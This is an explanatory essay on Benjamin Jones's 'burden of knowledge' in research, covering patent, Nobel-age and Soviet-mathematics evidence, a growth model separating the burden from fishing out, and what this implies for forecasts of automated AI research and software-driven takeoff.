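# Would Automated AI Researchers Escape the Rising Burden of Knowledge?

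## What is the burden of knowledge, and why ask whether AI would carry it?

The burden of knowledge is the rising amount a researcher must learn before they can add something new. The term comes from the economics of innovation. Benjamin F. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, set out the idea in a 2005 working paper, *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, and the *Review of Economic Studies* published a revised version in January 2009. Economists now count the burden among the reasons progress takes more and more researchers.

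AI companies are trying to automate AI research, and forecasts of how fast AI would then improve rely on evidence from research done by humans. If human research slows down partly because people take so long to learn what is already known, those forecasts may include a slowdown that automated researchers wouldn't face.

### The climb to the frontier

In the 2008 version of the paper, Jones starts from two observations. People are not born at the knowledge frontier, the edge of what is known in a field, so researchers must reach it before they can extend it. The distance to the frontier also differs between fields and changes over time.

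The first observation holds because knowledge in a person's head can't be handed over whole, as other kinds of wealth can. Someone who buys a machine has all of it at once, but nobody can transfer an understanding of thermodynamics that way. Each person starts with little knowledge and absorbs more at a limited rate, so training takes up a significant part of a life, and the next generation has to begin again.

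The growth of knowledge makes this harder. Isaac Newton wrote to Robert Hooke in 1676 that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Growth economists have usually treated this idea as good news, since old knowledge helps to produce new knowledge. Jones points out that researchers must first learn the old knowledge, which takes longer as it accumulates.

People can respond by training for longer, which leaves less of a career for research. They can also specialise more narrowly, which keeps training manageable but means each can do less alone. Narrow experts then need colleagues who know the rest, so teams grow. In United States patent records, Jones found that inventors trained for longer, specialised more and worked in larger teams over time. Current work, such as *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026), is still framed around these predictions.

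Jones's model represents the foundations of an area, such as aircraft design, as a circle, and each researcher masters an arc of it. A team can carry out an idea only if its members' arcs together cover the whole circle. Someone who has mastered a third of the circle needs two partners, and someone who has mastered a quarter needs three. Researchers with longer arcs have more ideas because they have more knowledge to combine, but a longer arc takes longer to learn, and the time needed rises as knowledge deepens. If the extra education people take on doesn't keep up, each generation masters shorter arcs than the last.

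Jones illustrates this with the invention of the microprocessor, a computer's central processor on a single chip, drawing on a 1995 account by Malone. Ted Hoff had the original inspiration, and Stan Mazor joined him in developing it. They had an architecture, a plan of what the parts of the chip should do, but did not really know how to turn it into a working design. Malone judged that probably only one person in the world, Federico Faggin, knew how to do that. Jones calls the microprocessor "one person's inspiration, but several people's invention". Hoff could perhaps have learned chip design himself, but he would have invented nothing while he was learning. Working with Faggin saved that time but made the invention depend on finding him.

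Narrow expertise also limits creativity in a way that a good partner does not fully make up for. In *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones describes creativity as combining existing things in new ways. There are far too many possible combinations to try, so people rely on expertise to pick the promising ones, and they can only pick among things they know. Jones quotes Albert Einstein, who complained in 1932 that knowledge had deepened in every science while "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited". Einstein thought each investigator would inevitably work on a smaller and smaller section of knowledge.

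### Two reasons for falling research productivity

Economists measure the slowdown through research productivity, the rate of progress per unit of research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the growth rate of whatever the research improves, divided by the number of researchers. (This Jones is Charles I. Jones of Stanford, a different economist.) The paper counts ideas in proportional terms, so a constant flow of new ideas means constant exponential growth.

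Computer chips are their best-known case. Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows around 35% a year. The industry kept up that pace for nearly half a century, but eventually needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, a figure repeated in the published 2020 version. Because the growth rate stayed the same while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, research productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level, a decline of about 6.8% a year.

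That ratio shows that progress came to require more effort, but not why. One explanation is fishing out, in which researchers have already made the easier discoveries and the remaining ones are harder for anyone to make. Another is the burden of knowledge, which consists of the years researchers spend learning a field and the gaps that remain in their knowledge. A researcher who somehow started work with complete command of a field would escape this burden, but fishing out would still slow them down.

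Benjamin Jones models fishing out and the burden of knowledge separately. One parameter sets how the state of technology affects a researcher's output, and it can be negative, for fishing out, or positive, if new tools make discovery easier. Another sets how much output a researcher loses by knowing a narrower range of things. The two parameters act in much the same way in the model's equation for long-run growth, so Jones offers two readings. The burden may be the mechanism behind what other economists have called fishing out, in which case ideas need not be running out. Or fishing out may happen as well, in addition to the burden.

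If humans do all the research, the choice of reading matters little, since progress requires more people either way. It matters more if some researchers might not be human. Jones came close to this point in 2008, when he considered how the burden might ease. A scientific revolution could simplify what researchers have to learn. Knowledge transfer between generations could also speed up enough to outpace the growth of the stock, but he thought that the rate of transfer "probably faces physiological limits". The remedies he had in mind were teachers' pay and curriculum design. Physiological limits would not apply to a computer program, although it may have other limits.

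### What it means to automate AI research

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that can do the work of a human AI researcher without human help. It would choose questions, design and run experiments, write the code, interpret the results and decide what to try next. No such system exists yet, but companies have already handed much of the work to AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Anthropic reports AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced humans can finish in hours or days.

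AI improves through more computing power and through better software, which here includes a model's design, its training methods, its data and the tools around it. Better software can enlarge a research workforce without new chips. Some improvements reduce the computing power needed to run a model, so the same chips can run more copies of it or run each copy faster. Others make each copy a better researcher. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conservatively estimate that running efficiency improves about threefold a year, and they compare efficiency gains in general to owning more hardware. At that rate, chips that run a thousand automated researchers this year would run three thousand of the same quality next year.

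The larger workforce can then look for further improvements to the software. In a software-driven takeoff, this loop makes AI progress accelerate rapidly while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems reached expert level at running costs like today's, one leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ.

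Adding researchers does not guarantee that progress will speed up, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers, and each later doubling again doubles the number of researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, rising from 2 to 6 to 18, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and progress keeps speeding up. The tipping point is when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers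 as the last.

### The puzzle in the forecasts

Nobody can yet observe how quickly improvements get harder for fully automated researchers, so forecasters use the human record. They compare the growth of research effort in a field such as image recognition with the gains in software efficiency over the same years. They express the result as the returns to software research, or r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. The estimates that Forethought relies on use the number of human researchers as a stand-in for effort. Forethought treats full automation as a special case of the same relationship, in which AI systems do the work.

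That step is safe if research takes more labour because the problems themselves are harder. Forethought attributes diminishing returns to researchers solving the easiest problems first. Chan and colleagues give the same reason, and add that extra researchers may duplicate one another's efforts or struggle to work in parallel. But head counts reflect only the combined effect of any changes in the difficulty of the problems and the capability of the researchers. In the toy model, a doubling can take more human labour because it needs more papers, or because each person writes fewer papers after a longer education and with a narrower view of the field.

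A small difference can matter near the tipping point. As an invented example, suppose that in some field each doubling of efficiency took 2.1 times as much human labour as the one before. If that figure applied directly to AI researchers, their progress would gradually slow. But suppose the burden of knowledge also cut the average human's output by a tenth over each of those intervals. The number of papers needed then rose only about 1.9 times per doubling, and the progress of AI researchers whose output held steady would accelerate. A loss of a tenth per doubling would be very steep in a field where, by Forethought's estimate, efficiency doubles about every six months. A smaller loss would change the outcome only in a field even closer to the tipping point.

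*Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the burden of knowledge lowers the productivity of human researchers but would not constrain an artificial general intelligence that could read every relevant publication instantly. The post infers that models that let AI stand in for a human researcher may understate AI's effects, an idea it credits to Tom Houlden and does not test. It also makes the strong assumption that having read all the research is enough to be ready to extend it. Jones is more guarded in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), where he writes that AI's capacity to bring together wide-ranging knowledge "may" be an essential advantage over people, each of whom can know only a shrinking share of the whole.

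It is easier to judge whether machines would escape the burden by asking a separate question about each of the three human responses. The first question concerns training time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that new copies of an AI system can begin with identical weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and need no years of education. A developer therefore doesn't have to repeat the training for each copy, as human society must for each person. It remains unclear how much training each model needs and whether that amount grows as the frontier of knowledge advances.

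Whether AI would need to specialise is a separate question. Developers train general-purpose models on text from every field, so a single system covers more fields than any human could. But Hoff and Mazor had a general knowledge of chips and still lacked what Faggin knew. To do without specialists, an AI system would need that kind of depth in many fields at once.

If a system had such depth, its copies would not need one another to fill gaps in their knowledge. They might still need to divide up a project to finish it sooner, and then they would have to avoid repeating each other's work and fit the results together. Trammell expects automated researchers to be much easier to coordinate than humans, but still thinks there is a limit at any given time to how many can work together productively.

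## What shows that human researchers carry a growing burden?

Nobody can measure the burden of knowledge directly, so economists look for longer training, narrower expertise and larger teams. They find all three in the records of patents and scientific papers. Showing that accumulated knowledge caused these trends is harder, because cheaper travel, a shortage of jobs or new customs about who is listed as an author could have produced some of them.

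### Jones's six facts

The best-known evidence comes from Jones, who studied 2.1 million United States patents from 1975 to 1999. The records list each patent's inventors and the earlier patents it cites. Jones reconstructed individual careers by matching inventors' names across patents. He then examined how three measures changed over time and how they differed between patents with more and less existing knowledge behind them.

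| Measure | Change over time | Patents with more knowledge behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | From 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period | More inventors |
| Chance that a solo inventor changes field between patents | Down about 6% a decade | Lower chance |
| Age at first patent | Up 0.66 years a decade | Almost no difference |

The number of inventors per patent grew in all 36 technology categories that Jones examined, and for every kind of patent owner, including companies and governments. It grew about twice as fast for patents from the United States as for those from abroad.

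Specialisation is harder to observe because the Patent Office classifies inventions rather than inventors. Jones assumed that specialised inventors find it harder to change fields, so he calculated how often an inventor's next patent fell into a different one of the office's 414 classes. He counted only inventors working alone, because a specialised inventor can still patent in a new field by joining a team. He also counted only pairs of patents with applications less than about three years apart, because the records stop in 1999 and later inventors would otherwise have had less time to change fields.

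On average, 53.5% of these next patents fell into a new class. That share fell by about three percentage points a decade between 1975 and 1993, or roughly 6% of its average level. The decline appeared in 34 of the 36 categories. However, it describes only people who still worked alone as teams became common, and they may differ from other inventors.

Patent records contain no birth dates, so Jones used a program to look up the names and zip codes of 224,152 inventors on AnyBirthday.com, a website that drew on American public records. It found a unique match for 56,281 of them. The time trend is based on only the 6,541 who first appeared in the patent records from 1985 onwards and between the ages of 25 and 35. Jones applied these limits to be reasonably sure that an inventor's first patent in the records really was their first. The sample is also not random, because zip codes appear only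 for inventors who had not yet signed their rights over to an employer or anyone else. Jones found that the trend remained when he adjusted for this and other differences, but the year of application explains less than 1% of the variation in age among the 6,541 inventors.

Jones uses age at first patent as a proxy for the end of training. He defends this by noting that inventors take little time between inventions, and that this gap has not grown.

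To compare deep and shallow areas of knowledge, Jones counted the patents in each patent's citation tree, which consists of the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. A bigger tree suggests more underlying knowledge. Near the average depth, patents with trees one standard deviation larger had about 0.1 more inventors on average. The difference grew with depth, reaching about one inventor among patents with very large trees. Bigger teams tended to cite slightly less, so heavier citing doesn't explain their larger trees. The link between depth and team size grew stronger once Jones adjusted for the difference in citing.

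Inventors in deeper fields were barely older when they first patented, which is surprising if deep knowledge takes longer to learn. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average and patents for amusement devices had 1.41, so drugs look like a much deeper field. Yet drug inventors first patented at an average age of 29.9 and inventors of amusement devices at 29.5. Across all patents, one standard deviation of extra depth was associated with a delay of at most about a tenth of a year.

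Jones's explanation is that people choose their field. If one field demanded years of extra study for the same income, people would go elsewhere until the rewards evened out. As a result, people are willing to get the same amount of education for any field, and those who choose a field with more to learn master a smaller part of it. Over time, a growing market for inventions can raise the reward for education in every field, so training lengthens in all of them.

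This is plausible, but Jones built the model to fit the six facts, so they aren't an independent test of it. The comparison of ages between fields also included only people who first patented between 23 and 33, so a field with many late starters would not have stood out much, though Jones reports similar results for other age ranges.

His best argument from the patent data combines two of the trends, longer study and narrower specialization. People who study for longer should know more and work more broadly. If they specialize more narrowly instead, the amount they must learn to reach the frontier has probably grown. The argument is weaker if some of the extra years are spent on something other than learning.

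### Later starts

A late start would matter less if people made up for it afterwards, which Jones (2005) examined for exceptional careers in *Age and Great Invention*. He collected the ages at which Nobel Prize winners did their prize-winning research and at which inventors produced the advances listed in almanacs of technology. The average age rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Only 7% of the people in the data had made a major contribution by age 26, as Albert Einstein and Paul Dirac both did.

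An ageing population could have produced this rise by itself, since a country with more 50-year-olds will get more discoveries from them. To account for this, Jones combined the ages of American innovators with census data on population by age to estimate how productive each age group was. He found that great innovators began their active careers at about 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000, and did not become more productive later in life to compensate. Other things being equal, their lifetime potential for major contributions fell by about 30%.

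The almanacs gave a similar trend, which makes it less likely that the Nobel trend arose only because committees came to favour older people. Jones also checked athletes, who don't have to learn more with each generation. The ages of baseball's most valuable players and of record-breakers in track and field had not risen. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because athletes peak so young that an ageing population would hardly change these ages.

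Longer formal education accounts for about half of the eight-year delay, since the age at which Nobel winners received their highest degree rose by about four years over the century. Some of the remaining delay may also have been spent learning. The physicist Philip Anderson recalled learning crystallography and solid state physics at Bell Labs after his PhD. But researchers can also spend years in temporary posts waiting for a permanent one, and we can't tell from the ages alone how much of the delay was learning and how much was waiting.

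Jones argues that people need not study for longer just because education has become more valuable. A researcher who wants to achieve as much as possible weighs what another year of study would add to later work against the work lost during that year. If everything they learn becomes twice as useful, the gain and the value of the lost work both double, so the best time to stop studying doesn't change. If they need more basic knowledge, that time can come later. This reasoning assumes that researchers choose when to stop studying, and a long job queue or a compulsory extra year takes that choice away. Academic job queues are a less convincing explanation for the inventors in Jones's age data, who had all held at least one patent without assigning it to an employer.

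*Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation* (Cui, Lin and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) raises the question of whether scientists become less original as their careers go on, which would make a late start more harmful. Much of the research on this question uses the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) reports that among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of writing a paper in the top 5% for disruption fell over their careers. It fell more slowly for those who explored more fields, and these generalists were about as likely to write such a paper late in their careers as specialists were early on.

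It is unclear how much this shows about originality. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) confirms, in an analysis of 23 million papers, that disruption scores decline with academic age, but argues for rethinking what the scores mean. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects the measure in its title. The argument has another gap, because *The Longevity of Innovation* reports results by career age, and someone who starts at 31 has a career age of zero then. If originality declines with years in the profession rather than years of life, starting late doesn't reduce it.

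### Narrower expertise and the pivot penalty

The narrowing that Jones found among solo inventors also appears among scientists. In *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, Risha, Lin and colleagues sorted papers into 292 fields and called a scientist a specialist if at least half of their papers were in one field. By this measure, the share of generalists fell from about 49% in the 1960s to 36% in the 2010s. Among interdisciplinary teams, those made up only of generalists were 31% more likely to produce highly disruptive papers than those made up only of specialists, after adjusting for team size, year and career age. That fits Jones's view that a partner's knowledge is an imperfect substitute for one's own, though the doubts about the disruption index apply here too.

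Not all studies find that researchers are becoming narrower. Risha and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Zeng and colleagues, *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*. Scientists could be switching topics more and still becoming narrower if they now move more often between neighbouring topics and less often between whole fields. More recently, *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* reports only modest changes in the breadth of established researchers and an estimated 37% growth in team size between 2010 and 2022.

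The pivot penalty is the loss of impact researchers suffer when they move away from their earlier work. The main evidence, which Jones presented in his San Francisco talk, comes from a 2025 *Nature* paper by Hill and colleagues. They scored each new paper from zero to one by how far it departed from its authors' earlier work. Zero meant that the authors drew on their usual kinds of material, and one meant that the material was completely new to them. The further researchers moved, the smaller their chance of a high-impact paper. That chance fell more steeply with distance in the 1990s than in the 1970s, and more steeply still in the 2010s. Patents showed the same pattern.

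A growing burden would produce this result, because newcomers to a field have more to catch up on than they used to, but other things could as well. The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, commissioned *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version of the paper. The evaluator suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might contribute, and also questioned the use of journals instead of fields in the analysis.

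Part of the penalty may come from how insiders judge outsiders. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that people who apply for a PhD outside their previous discipline are at a disadvantage, even though they have no established expertise or reputation to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline appears to remove about three quarters of that disadvantage. A letter probably wouldn't help that much if the applicants simply lacked the knowledge. But those who got in were less likely to graduate, so the admissions committees may have been right to doubt them. A constant prejudice against outsiders also wouldn't explain why the penalty has steepened since the 1970s.

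People may also specialise because it helps their careers. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) reviews a 2007 study in which Erin Leahey found that more specialised sociologists published and earned more, although a later study by Leahey and colleagues linked specialisation to worse chances of promotion. *The Longevity of Innovation* also reports that generalists publish less. If universities hire and promote by counting papers, scientists have a reason to stay in one field regardless of how much there is to learn in others.

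### Larger teams

Team growth is the easiest trend to document. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi showed in 2007 that average team size rose over the second half of the twentieth century in 170 of 171 fields of science and engineering, all 54 fields of social science and 24 of 27 fields of the arts and humanities. Papers by teams also gained citations relative to papers by individuals. Even in mathematics, where people need little equipment and have a reputation for working alone, the share of papers by teams rose from 19% to 57%.

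A trend this general has many possible causes, and *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) lists several. Email and cheaper travel made it easier to collaborate at a distance. Some sciences came to depend on expensive shared equipment, such as particle accelerators. Laboratories began to give authorship to people they would once have thanked in the acknowledgements. And as universities demanded more publications for promotion, academics could guard against a failed project by joining several. Agrawal and colleagues point out that these explanations also fit some of Jones's facts.

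### The Soviet mathematics study

To separate knowledge from the other causes, Agrawal and colleagues used the collapse of the Soviet Union, which suddenly moved the frontier for some researchers and not for others. Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but their government restricted travel and foreign publication, and few outsiders read Russian. Around 1990 their work became widely available. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the *New York Times* in 1990 that he had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague for help. Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on such problems.

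The Soviets had been much stronger in some subfields than in others. Agrawal and colleagues used a ranking of 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics by the ratio of Soviet to American papers in the late 1980s. Integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations ranked highest. The main comparison is between these three and the bottom three, using about 133,000 papers from 1970 to 2010. It leaves out every paper with a Soviet author, so new partnerships with Soviet mathematicians can't account for the result.

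Average team size rose from 1.34 before 1990 to 1.78 afterwards in the Soviet-strong subfields, and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the Soviet-weak ones. After adjusting for lasting differences between subfields and for changes common to all of them, the estimated extra growth in the Soviet-strong subfields is about 8%. The gap between the two groups was stable from 1971 to 1990, then widened until the end of the data. Email or changing authorship habits could explain this only if they had increased team size more in the Soviet-strong subfields starting around 1990, and there is no obvious reason why they would have.

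Two further checks support the idea that new knowledge was responsible. In a smaller sample of 1,012 papers from leading journals, non-Soviet mathematicians in the Soviet-strong subfields increased their citations of Soviet work more than others did. Authors in those subfields also became more specialised, as the number of narrow subject areas they had published in over the previous five years fell by about 7% relative to authors elsewhere. This number fell by about 6% among people five years into their publishing careers, but by only about 1% when the same individuals were followed over time. So most of the narrowing came from a change in who was publishing, as one would expect if mathematicians settle on how broadly they work while they are training.

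Emigration could also explain the extra team growth. Many Soviet mathematicians left after 1990, mostly for America and Europe, and tougher competition for jobs might have pushed people there to collaborate. To check this, Agrawal and colleagues looked at journals based in Japan, which had no documented influx of Soviet mathematicians, and still found extra team growth of about 7%. The published version of the study, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), also reports the effect in countries outside the United States.

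The result is less secure than the number of papers suggests. The main comparison involves only six subfields, so an unrelated change in one or two of them could sway it. When Agrawal and colleagues compared the subfields where Soviet research was strongest with all the others, the effect shrank to between 4% and 5%. When they used the full ranking of 33 subfields instead of two groups, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They also warn that researchers might absorb knowledge more easily when it builds up gradually than when it arrives all at once.

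They roughly attribute 24% of the growth of teams in the Soviet-strong subfields to the new knowledge, dividing the 8% by the total rise of 33%. The true share could be higher, because the ordinary accumulation of knowledge may have enlarged teams in every subfield. It could be lower in sciences such as physics, where shared equipment matters more.

The study also measures how mathematicians responded to new knowledge, not how much it burdened them. Diaconis was delighted to have the Soviet results. New knowledge gives people more to work with as well as more to learn. A mathematician who joins a larger team to use it may well be more productive than before. In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili used the same event to compare specialists with generalists. They argue that specialists do better than generalists where knowledge is changing fast, and worse where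 it changes slowly. Specializing can therefore be a sensible way to keep up, even if people lose something by it.

### Does knowledge really pile up?

Some critics doubt that researchers must learn more as knowledge grows, because new theories often replace old ones. Jones had allowed for such revolutions. For example, by the fifteenth century, astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe needed years to master the system of extra loops their predecessors had built up to describe the planets' paths. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, and later astronomers could improve on his model without learning most of the old system.

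It is unclear how often a new theory spares researchers from learning the old one. Physics students still learn Newton's mechanics before Einstein's, because Newton's laws remain an excellent approximation in most situations. Whoever proposes a replacement also has to know the existing theory well enough to show where it fails, so it is mainly the next generation that has less to learn.

The same critics point out that people can use knowledge without having it. A software founder can buy a laptop without knowing how to make its chips, and biologists use electron microscopes they could never build. This is a fair criticism of Jones's citation trees, which count every patent behind an invention even if a modern inventor can buy the relevant part off the shelf. But better tools can't have removed the whole burden, since solo inventors had them too and still became less likely to change fields.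 People can also skip learning how a tool works only if they don't need to change it, so anyone trying to improve a chip still has to understand chips.

A third objection is that institutions make scientists start later, stay in their field and work in bigger groups. Funders and reviewers may favour established researchers and safe, labour-intensive projects, and universities may respond to growing numbers of applicants by adding hurdles. If so, better institutions could reverse all three trends. This may well be part of what has happened in universities, but it doesn't easily explain why the teams behind company patents also grew, or why mathematicians' teams grew faster in the subfields where Soviet work had been strongest.

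Institutions explain later starts more convincingly than they explain the other two trends. Age at first invention hardly varies with the depth of a field, and no study like the Soviet one shows how much of the delay is spent learning. Team growth is far better documented, and a direct test supports the burden of knowledge as a cause, but several other causes clearly contribute.

Narrower expertise is the trend most clearly linked to accumulated knowledge. Solo inventors change fields less than they used to, and less in deeper areas, and mathematicians specialised more after the Soviet work arrived. Shared equipment and generous authorship can enlarge a team, but they give its members no reason to know less. Incentives to publish may keep academics in one field, but they apply much less to people who patent alone. Easier communication is a more plausible alternative, since people can specialise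 when partners are easy to find, but it doesn't explain why the change in mathematics was concentrated in subfields where Soviet researchers were strong. An AI system that was truly expert in many fields at once would therefore avoid the part of the human burden with the best evidence.

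## How much of the slowdown in research productivity does the burden explain?

Researchers may be starting later and knowing less of their fields without losing much output. Estimating the loss requires a model that connects what researchers know to how fast technology improves. Jones built one, and it leads to a formula for long-run growth with a separate term for the burden of knowledge. The formula also shows why the burden's share of the slowdown is so hard to measure.

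### Jones's growth model

In the model, people are either production workers or researchers. Each idea a researcher has adds a fixed amount to X, the output of one production worker.

Before starting work, a researcher picks an area such as aircraft or drugs and decides how much of its circle of knowledge to master. The circle has a circumference of 1, so someone with a breadth, b, of 0.25 has mastered a quarter of it. Its depth represents how much there is to know. Depth grows with productivity, X, as X^δ, so if δ is 3, doubling productivity makes the circle eight times as deep.

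The amount a researcher learns is breadth times depth, and the cost of learning it is that amount raised to the power ε. Once educated, each researcher has ideas at a rate proportional to

X^χ × L^(−σ) × b^β

where L is the number of researchers. The table explains the five parameters and gives each an invented value for an example.

| Parameter | What it controls | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
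| δ | How fast depth grows as productivity grows | 3 |
| ε | How steeply the cost of learning rises with the amount learned | 1 |
| χ | How existing technology affects a researcher's output (negative for fishing out, positive if new tools help) | 0 |
| σ | How much output each researcher loses to duplication as their number grows | 0.5 |
| β | How much a researcher's output depends on breadth | 0.5 |

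Researchers choose their breadth by weighing its benefit against its cost. Widening an arc by 1% brings about β% more ideas, and so β% more income, but adds about ε% to the cost of education. It pays to keep widening until β times lifetime income from ideas equals ε times the cost of education. People therefore spend a fixed fraction of that income, β/ε, on learning. (β has to be smaller than ε, or it would always pay to learn more.)

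If productivity grows at a steady rate g, so do incomes and spending on education. Because of the power ε, the amount people learn grows at only g/ε, while depth grows at δg. Breadth is the amount learned divided by depth, so it grows at (1/ε − δ)g, which is negative if δ is greater than 1/ε. In that case each generation spends more on education but masters a smaller part of its field, as Jones's inventors seem to have done.

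Growth can stay steady only if the total flow of ideas grows as fast as productivity does. That flow is the number of researchers times the output of each. Writing g_L for the growth rate of the number of researchers, the condition is

g = χg + (1 − σ)g_L − β(δ − 1/ε)g

On the right, the first term is the effect of existing technology, the second is the contribution of extra researchers after duplication, and the third is the loss from narrower expertise. Collecting the terms that contain g gives Jones's formula:

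g = (1 − σ)g_L / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε))

With the values in the table, the numerator is 0.5 g_L and the denominator is 1 + 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 2, so long-run growth is 0.25 g_L. If the number of researchers grew by 4% a year, productivity would grow by 1% a year. Without the burden term, the denominator would be 1 and productivity would grow by 2% a year.

In the example, when productivity doubles, the circle becomes eight times as deep. Researchers spend twice as much on education and learn twice as much, so each masters an arc a quarter as long as before. A project that one person could once do now needs a team of four. Because β is 0.5, each person's output is proportional to the square root of their breadth, so it halves.

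The model leaves out some of the burden. It treats education as an expense, not as years taken out of a career. Jones analyzed a more general version in 2005, in which longer training reduces growth further. The model also assumes that forming and running teams takes no resources. The only loss in the formula comes from researchers having fewer ideas because they know less of their field.

### Why growth data can't separate the burden from fishing out

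The formula's denominator adds the burden term, β(δ − 1/ε), and subtracts χ, so a larger burden has exactly the same effect on growth as a lower χ. If the example had no burden but χ were −1, each doubling of productivity would make new ideas half as frequent for everyone, however much they knew. The denominator would still be 2, and growth would still be 0.25 g_L.

The two versions also require the same increase in researchers. For growth to stay steady as productivity doubles, the total flow of ideas must also double. But each researcher's output has halved, whether from narrowness or from fishing out, so the workforce has to make up a factor of four. Because of duplication, total output rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, so that number must rise 16-fold. No one could therefore tell the two versions apart using only the figures for growth and research employment.

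Even without fishing out or a burden, the number of researchers would have to rise fourfold, because each idea adds a fixed amount to productivity, and that amount is a smaller percentage of a larger total. Duplication raises the number further. So a fall in research productivity, as economists define it, does not by itself show that ideas are harder to find in any ordinary sense.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the work of Bloom and colleagues, similarly questions whether proportional growth should be the benchmark. Computer chips show how much the choice matters. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years for 40 years, the number added each year rises about a million-fold. With 18 times as many researchers, each would add more than 50,000 times as many transistors a year as a researcher did at the start.

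Proportional growth is still the right measure for many purposes. People notice the percentage by which their income rises more than the dollar amount, and a new chip's usefulness depends on how its transistor count compares with the old one's. But part of the slowdown needs no special explanation, and the burden can account for only some of the rest.

### How large is the slowdown?

Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in the whole economy as in computer chips. They examined industries, products and firms, and almost everywhere research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. By their measure, research effort in the United States has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity growth has been flat or declining.

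They measure research effort by dividing spending on research by the average earnings of men with at least a bachelor's degree, and call the result the effective number of researchers. Unlike a head count, this gives more weight to researchers who earn more, on the assumption that someone who earns twice as much probably contributes twice as much. But it doesn't correct for a decline in the average graduate's ability, which two economists think has happened.

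### Are researchers less able than they used to be?

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that much of the decline in research productivity comes from who becomes a researcher. When there are few research jobs, they can go to the people with the most talent for research. As the number of jobs grows, less talented people have to fill them. By their count, the number of American researchers rose more than sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and researchers grew from 0.6% to 1.4% of the labour force.

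Nobody has records of research ability going back to 1960, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings. In their model, people have a general ability that raises earnings in any graduate job, plus separate abilities for research and for other graduate work. They choose whether to go to college, and then whether to go into research, based on where they expect to do best.

Two patterns in the earnings data suggest that expansion lowered researchers' average ability. Earnings spread out among both researchers and other graduates, as expected if colleges began admitting people with a wider range of abilities. People who left research had also been earning less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin of the profession were weaker than average. The estimated decline comes from the growth of college education. Researchers became a smaller share of all graduates over the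 period, which by itself would have slightly raised their average ability.

The 2024 draft estimates that average ability fell by about 49%. In an appendix updated in July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) estimate a fall of 52.6% from 1960 to 2021. When they use data from 1970 onwards and let average ability differ between immigrants and people born in the United States, the estimated fall is 31.7%, compared with a baseline of 37.6%. They treat this version as an extreme case because it implies implausibly large differences between the two groups. If average ability did fall by half, a sixfold increase in researchers only tripled total ability, and research productivity would have fallen to a third of its earlier level instead of a sixth.

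This also explains the problem with Bloom and colleagues' measure. If average ability halves while the pay for a given amount of ability stays the same, average pay and spending per researcher both halve. Dividing spending by average pay then gives the same number of researchers as before, although they can do only half as much.

Other evidence supports this. American scientists and engineers in a group first surveyed in 1997 had lower and more varied aptitude test scores than those in a group first surveyed in 1979, while other workers showed no such change. Ekerdt and Wu also cite a study by Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, who found that the average IQ of new PhD students in Denmark fell substantially when the country expanded its PhD programmes after 2002.

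The size of the estimate is less certain than its direction. Ekerdt and Wu assume that the spread of talent in the population stayed fixed, so they attribute wider gaps in pay to changes in who goes to college and into research. American employers may instead have begun to pay more for the same difference in talent. Pay also spread out among researchers under 35 and within occupations, so Ekerdt and Wu can rule out an ageing workforce or a shift between occupations as the reason for the wider gaps. Neither check rules out a change in the reward for talent, and their tests show that the result is particularly sensitive to how much earnings spread out.

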